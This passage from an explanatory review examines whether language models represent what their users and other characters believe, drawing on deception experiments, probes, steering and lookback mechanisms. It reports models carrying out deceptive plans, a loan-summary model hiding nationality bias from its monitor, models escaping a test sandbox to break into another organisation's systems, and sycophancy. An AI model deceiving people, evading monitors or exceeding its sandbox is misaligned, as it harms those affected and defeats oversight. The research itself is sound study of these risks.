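In another experiment, Shkolnikov gave the models a motive to conceal and described the consequences of telling the truth, but did not suggest how to respond. Adding an explicit tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Both models were thus much more inclined to carry out a deceptive plan than to come up with one.

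### What a transcript leaves open

Even when a model clearly writes something false, readers may disagree about whether it was trying to deceive anyone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why this is hard to settle. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Testing a deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers have too few.

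One difficulty is that the behaviour may be a conditioned response. A dog that whines by the door as if it needed the toilet may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden, without having any idea what its owner thinks. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it carries on whining, that supports the conditioning explanation.

They apply the same reasoning to a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities and penalised it if its summaries mentioned nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not detect. The summaries look the same whether the model planned this to hide what it was doing or just acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities.

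Role-play also makes these tests harder to interpret. In one honesty test, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House. There has been a security incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him it was, but also described its own ramrod-straight posture and the adrenaline in its veins. It seems to have been writing a story, and authors aren't trying to deceive readers when their characters say false things.

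Smith and colleagues showed Gemini prompts from the same collection of tests and asked who had probably written them. Gemini very often named AI safety researchers. Some models act differently when they identify a prompt as a test. The trading scenario raises the same doubt, because the model plays Alpha and the person who wrote the prompt knows what Alpha did.

The prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They did not have this difficulty when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its own identity. If so, its statement that it was Qwen was false but sincere. Training models to follow such instructions closely could also explain Gemini's answers, although the result with "pretend"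 counts against this.

Models sometimes explain why they gave a wrong answer. Smith and colleagues discuss a question about viruses from a user who claims that the right answer will help him build a weapon and asks for only a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan. The letter alone would look like a clear case of deception, but with the explanation the response looks more like an awkward attempt to refuse while still following the instruction.

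Shkolnikov identifies another source of false positives. A model usually picks among possible answers partly at random, so it can give a false answer even when it gives the true one a higher probability. To tell whether it favoured the false answer, researchers need the probabilities as well as the transcript.

A model's account of its own past can mislead in a similar way. Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE", so their replies did not record a choice. If such a model later names option three and then option seven, it has not lied about an earlier decision, because it never made one. Taylor and Bergen avoided this problem by having the model write down its choice before it sent the message.

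Smith and colleagues accept that the label is usually clear when the model writes in its reasoning that it will mislead the manager so that she doesn't reverse the trade. But researchers who relied on such statements would label deception as honest whenever the model didn't state its intent. Examples that researchers get by instructing a model to deceive may not solve this problem either. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that detectors trained on Llama 3.1 70B's spontaneous deception worked almost perfectly on instructed deception, while those trained on instructed deception did less well on spontaneous deception.

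Smith and colleagues recommend changing the scenario and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match what it should now believe about its target. Shkolnikov's comparison of an informed and an uninformed manager partly does this, as do the stories about Ann and the renamed boxes.

### How close this comes to pervasive use

Taylor and Bergen's models lied in a way that partly matches the regular, goal-directed lying Tiehen would find persuasive. Nobody told them to lie, and several lied mainly when it could help them win. But they lied in short games with an explicit reward, which is far from using theory of mind constantly and in many kinds of situations.

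Shkolnikov discusses a case in which models taking a test of hacking skills escaped from their isolated environment and broke into another organisation's systems. They adapted their plans over a long period and left messages for one another, which was persistent, goal-directed behaviour outside a word game. But someone can break into a computer by exploiting a software flaw without considering what anybody believes, so the incident is better evidence of technical skill than of theory of mind.

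Shkolnikov also objects that in all these cases the goal may have come from the prompt, the training data or the software that kept the model working. That matters more for whether a model has aims of its own than for whether it has beliefs about its audience. A press officer who lies on her employer's orders did not choose the goal, but she still has to consider what the journalists will believe.

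## Evidence from inside the model

A chatbot may avoid the word "positive" because of what it expects the patient to think, or out of habit, and its reply can look the same either way. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for the difference inside it by recording its activations, changing some of them and running the model again.

### Probes and interventions

Suppose we want to know whether a model represents that a patient has heard the word "positive" explained. We give it a thousand conversations, half of them with patients who have heard an explanation, and record the activations at one layer. We then train a probe on most of the recordings. A simple probe computes

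*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*),

where *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results and the constant. The function σ turns the total into a probability that the patient has heard the explanation. Training adjusts *w* and *b*, and the remaining conversations show how accurate the probe is.

High accuracy may mean little if the text gives the answer away, for example because every patient who has heard the explanation mentions a nurse. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares a probe's score with a floor, which is what a simple program can predict from the text alone, and a ceiling, which is the best possible score. The probe's share of the gap between them is

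(score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

For example, other researchers trained probes to recognise true statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, then tested them on statements about Spanish–English translations. The probes scored 0.97, while a program that used only the wording scored 0.49, no better than guessing. The maximum score is 1, so the probes covered 94% of the gap between the program's score and a perfect one (0.48 ÷ 0.51).

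A probe can score far above the floor even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers need to change the activations and see how the output changes. They can add a fixed pattern to the activations (steering) or copy activations from one run into another (patching). If activations copied from a conversation with an informed patient lead the model to write "positive" to an uninformed one, those activations affect its choice of words.

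In Pearl's terms, a probe can detect an association, whereas measuring an effect takes an intervention. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers may use associations as evidence of effects. Interventions need controls too, because almost any large change can disrupt a model. Researchers therefore compare the change they are testing with random changes of the same size.

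### Early results on belief tracking

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used both methods on false-belief stories. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and trained probes to predict whether Noor would believe the statement and whether it was actually true.

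They probed the model's attention heads. In Mistral 7B, probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not predict Noor's view of it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues then steered these heads towards the pattern for false statements that the character believes. The table shows how often two models correctly answered questions about what characters believed.

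| Model | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek 7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Random steering had almost no effect on Mistral, so the direction mattered. DeepSeek improved on one version but got worse on the other, and it got both right about as often as before. Steering may simply have made it more likely to answer that characters were mistaken. Mistral got both versions right more often, even though the researchers added the same pattern whether or not the character had seen the change. Mistral must therefore have had some information about what the character had seen, and steering helped it use that information.

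*Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for studying how other models work, reports a more selective intervention. It found separate attention heads for two belief states and adjusted them to suit each question. The adjustments improved the models' reasoning about beliefs and made only 1.1% to 1.4% of previously correct answers wrong.

### The lookback mechanism

These studies show that some activations affect answers about beliefs, but they don't show how a model gets from a story to an answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains much of that process, mainly in Llama 3 70B. In one of its stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that person has no belief about it.

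Prakash and colleagues call the basic operation a lookback. It works like a cloakroom, where the attendant pins a number to a coat and gives the owner a ticket with the same number. The model stores one copy of a label beside some information in the story and another copy where it will need that information later. Self-attention matches the two copies and fetches the information. To answer what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model uses two lookbacks:

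1. It labels each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second.
2. At the word "beer", it stores copies of the labels for Bob and the bottle, along with the label "first drink". This binds the three together.
3. When it reads the question, it copies the labels for Bob and the bottle to the end of the prompt. They match the copies stored at "beer", so it retrieves the label "first drink".
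4. It matches "first drink" with the same label at "beer" and retrieves the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues tested these steps by copying activations between stories, using 80 pairs of stories in each experiment. Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In the story above, the answer is coffee, the second drink. In another story, Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is tea, the first drink.

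The researchers copied the activations at the end of the prompt from the tea story into the coffee story. After layer 56, this changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activations contain the drink's name. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. At those layers, the activations seem to carry the label "first drink", which the model then looks up in whichever story it is reading.

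Similar experiments located the other steps:

| Information | Where the model holds it | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Order labels for characters and objects | At their names in the story | 20–34 |
| Copies of those labels, with the drink's own label | At the drink's name | 33–38 |
| Label of the drink that answers the question | At the end of the prompt | 34–52 |
| Name of that drink | At the end of the prompt | After 56 |

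The model uses a third lookback when the story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions. Bob then knows about the coffee, so the answer to what he believes the cup contains changes from "unknown" to "coffee". The model seems to create a label for the fact that Bob can see Carla. It puts one copy at the sentence that states this and another at the words that follow. When the copies match, it retrieves information about Carla and adds it to what Bob knows.

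To test this, the researchers copied activations from stories in which one character could see the other into stories in which he could not. Changing the sentence about who can see whom was enough in layers 10 to 23, and changing the question and answer tokens was enough after layer 31. In between, only the two together were enough, as we should expect if two copies of a label have to match. The experiments did not settle what the model retrieves. Prakash and colleagues think it is probably Carla's order label, which would let the model look up what she did.

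This is strong evidence that the model uses an organised procedure, at least in simple stories, but weaker evidence that the procedure represents beliefs. When the characters cannot see each other, asking what Bob believes the bottle contains has the same answer as asking what he put in it. The prompt also includes the rule that characters believe only what they have done or seen. A character who misses an action in these stories is ignorant rather than mistaken. Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same lookbacks in stories with false beliefs, but they could not repeat every experiment with those stories.

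Sahin and colleagues, who found that some of the same components process false beliefs and out-of-date photographs, worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, one of the other models that Prakash and colleagues examined. Middle-layer heads detect a mismatch with the world, and later heads retrieve the answer. The later heads may perform the second lookback, and the earlier ones may handle a step that the stories about drinks don't require.

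### From characters to the user

Bob and Carla, like Sally, are not the model's audience. The model can attach labels to them because the story names them, but users may never describe themselves.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of the user in a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They had language models write conversations with imaginary users and trained probes to read four user traits. The best probes were right about age in 98% of conversations, gender in 94%, education in 96% and socioeconomic status in 97%. Their dashboard showed real users the probes' estimates of these traits, which the users could correct.

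Garg found that a program that only counted short strings of text in the same conversations scored between 92% and 98%. The imaginary users had been assigned traits to act out, so their words revealed those traits. The probes' accuracy therefore doesn't settle whether the model represents its users.

Chen and colleagues' interventions are better evidence. They steered the model towards opposite values of a user trait, such as high and low education, and asked GPT-4 to match the two replies to the two values. GPT-4 matched them correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the trait. In one example, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but said there were no direct flights after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low.

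In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked a model multiple-choice questions about the users in a set of mostly real conversations and adversarial prompts. They compressed the model's activations into 128 numbers, training the compression so that a second copy of the model, given those numbers but not the conversation, would give the same answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the numbers to target one trait switched 78% of the model's answers about that trait, compared with 13% for random changes. The targeted changes also switched 37% of its answers about other traits, so the intervention was only partly selective.

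The changes also affected behaviour. Making the user seem well-intentioned reduced Llama's refusal rate for the same harmful requests from 98% to 62%. Making the user seem male instead of female had about as little effect as a random change.

Holmov and colleagues call these representations the model's beliefs about its user. But they are more like the doctor's belief that her patient has no medical training than her belief about what he will think. Their list of 13 traits includes gender, education, mood and intentions. The trait closest to a belief is the user's trust in AI. However, the direction for trust was almost the same as the directions for being well-intentioned, friendly and tolerant of errors, so it may represent little more than whether the user seems hostile.

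Newer tools can describe a model's activations without a fixed list of traits. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a method that turns activations into a written description, then tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. The method identified traits such as the user's gender when applied to Claude models, including Opus 4.6. Such a tool might one day produce the description "the user thinks the result is good news". That description would be worth investigating, but it could not be taken as proof, because the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful.

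Users' traits also affect how newer models behave. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they infer that the user is a particular AI researcher. This effect depends on who the user is, so it provides little evidence about whether the models represent what the user thinks.

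Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, comes closer because it involves a user's opinion. *When Truth Is Overridden* describes patching activations between prompts that do and don't state the user's opinion, to see whether the model's answer changes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes reliably separated sycophantic from other responses in two models.

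Suppose a patient writes that his positive nodes must be good news. If a chatbot represents his belief, it should do so whether it agrees with him or corrects him. A probe for sycophancy distinguishes agreeing from correcting, so it may not detect that representation. Patching could also transfer a tendency to give the patient's answer instead of a representation of what he thinks.

### When a representation counts as a belief

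Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for treating an internal state as a belief. They wrote about a model's beliefs in general, but the conditions also apply to beliefs about an audience:

| Condition | What it requires | Applied to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is usually right where we would expect the model to be right | It usually predicts how he will interpret a sentence |
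| Coherence | It fits with the model's other beliefs | If he will think the cancer has not spread, he will not expect treatment for its spread |
| Uniformity | The model represents beliefs in the same way across subjects | The same kind of state predicts misreadings of a diagnosis and of directions to a room |
| Use | It guides what the model does | It affects whether the model writes "positive" |

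No single condition is enough to identify a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many patterns in a model to be roughly coherent, whether or not they are beliefs. Accuracy can also mislead. In earlier work, they showed that probes trained to recognise true statements failed on the same statements with "not" added, so the probes had not found a general representation of truth.

More recent probes handle negation better, but reading a model's beliefs is still difficult. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which Cooney verified using the models' written reasoning. The detectors that relied on activations or word probabilities did much worse on these models than on models instructed to lie. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, partly because such reasoning had been used to verify the beliefs. These results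 are a reason to be cautious about reading a model's beliefs about a reader's mind.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that internal evidence cannot identify beliefs unless researchers also study behaviour in many contexts. One reason is that a model might accept a claim without believing it. A doctor running late might proceed as though her patient understood her, even though she doubts it, but she would check if the stakes were higher. Acceptance depends on practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence, so researchers would have to vary both the stakes and the evidence to tell them apart. A probe trained in one kind of situation could not distinguish them.

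They support their view with an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish use an electric field to find objects, and researchers first studied the fish's responses by applying signals to the whole body. The researchers had to watch the fish hunt to learn that prey produce much more localised signals. When they applied signals of that kind, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed.

Holmov and colleagues' results illustrate the problem in language models. On a scale where 1 is perfect, probes trained on prompts in which users stated their traits scored 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on Llama's inferences from natural conversations. A probe trained on patients who say "I think this is good news" might miss the same belief in a patient who merely sounds relieved.

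Internal evidence is still useful despite Friedman and Duede's objection, because behaviour in many contexts may fit both a belief about the patient and a complicated rule about words. An intervention can help decide between them. Their objection is strongest against calling a pattern a belief after finding it in only one artificial task.

### A belief about how the model's own words will be taken

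A representation of this kind has to depend on both the hearer and the wording. Suppose the cancer has spread and the model is considering two ways to tell the patient. What he will believe depends on whether someone has explained "positive" to him:

| | If the model writes "positive" | If it writes "has spread" |
|---|---|---|
| He has not heard the explanation | He will think it has not spread | He will think it has spread |
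| He has heard the explanation | He will think it has spread | He will think it has spread |

A pattern of activations that represents the word "positive" would differ between the columns, and one that represents the patient's lack of information would differ between the rows. A pattern that represents what the patient will believe should distinguish the top left cell from the others. It should also appear before the model chooses a word, even when nobody has asked what the patient will think, because otherwise it could not influence that choice.

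Researchers could then alter the pattern in a conversation with an informed patient, so that it predicts a misunderstanding. The model should become less likely to write "positive", or more likely to explain it. If asked, it should still say that the cancer has spread. Its estimate of the patient's education should not change. The steering that made direct flights to Hawaii disappear would fail a test like this, because it changed what the model said about the world.

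Changing the model's goal would rule out another explanation, that the pattern merely discourages the word "positive". If that were all it did, altering the pattern should have the same effect whatever the model's goal. But if the pattern represents a predicted misunderstanding, strengthening it should make a model playing a doctor who wants to hide the bad news *more* likely to write "positive".

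The story of Ann and the renamed boxes could provide a similar test for a third-order belief. Suppose Ann knows that the model was told about the new nicknames, and the model has to keep her away from the contract. The contract is in the box now called "draft", so the model should write "final" to send her to the other box. Researchers could patch in activations from a version in which the model is helping Ann, who wrongly thinks it doesn't know the names were swapped. The right answer in that version is also "final", because she expects the model to use the old names.

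If the patch transfers only that answer, or a rule to use the contract box's old name, the model will keep writing "final". If it transfers the belief that Ann expects the old names, the model should switch to "draft", which she would now take to mean the other box. That answer would be wrong in both of the original stories, so copying could not easily explain it. Researchers would have to get the same result in letters, directions and ordinary conversations, where the prompt doesn't point out what the reader believes, to meet Friedman and Duede's objection.
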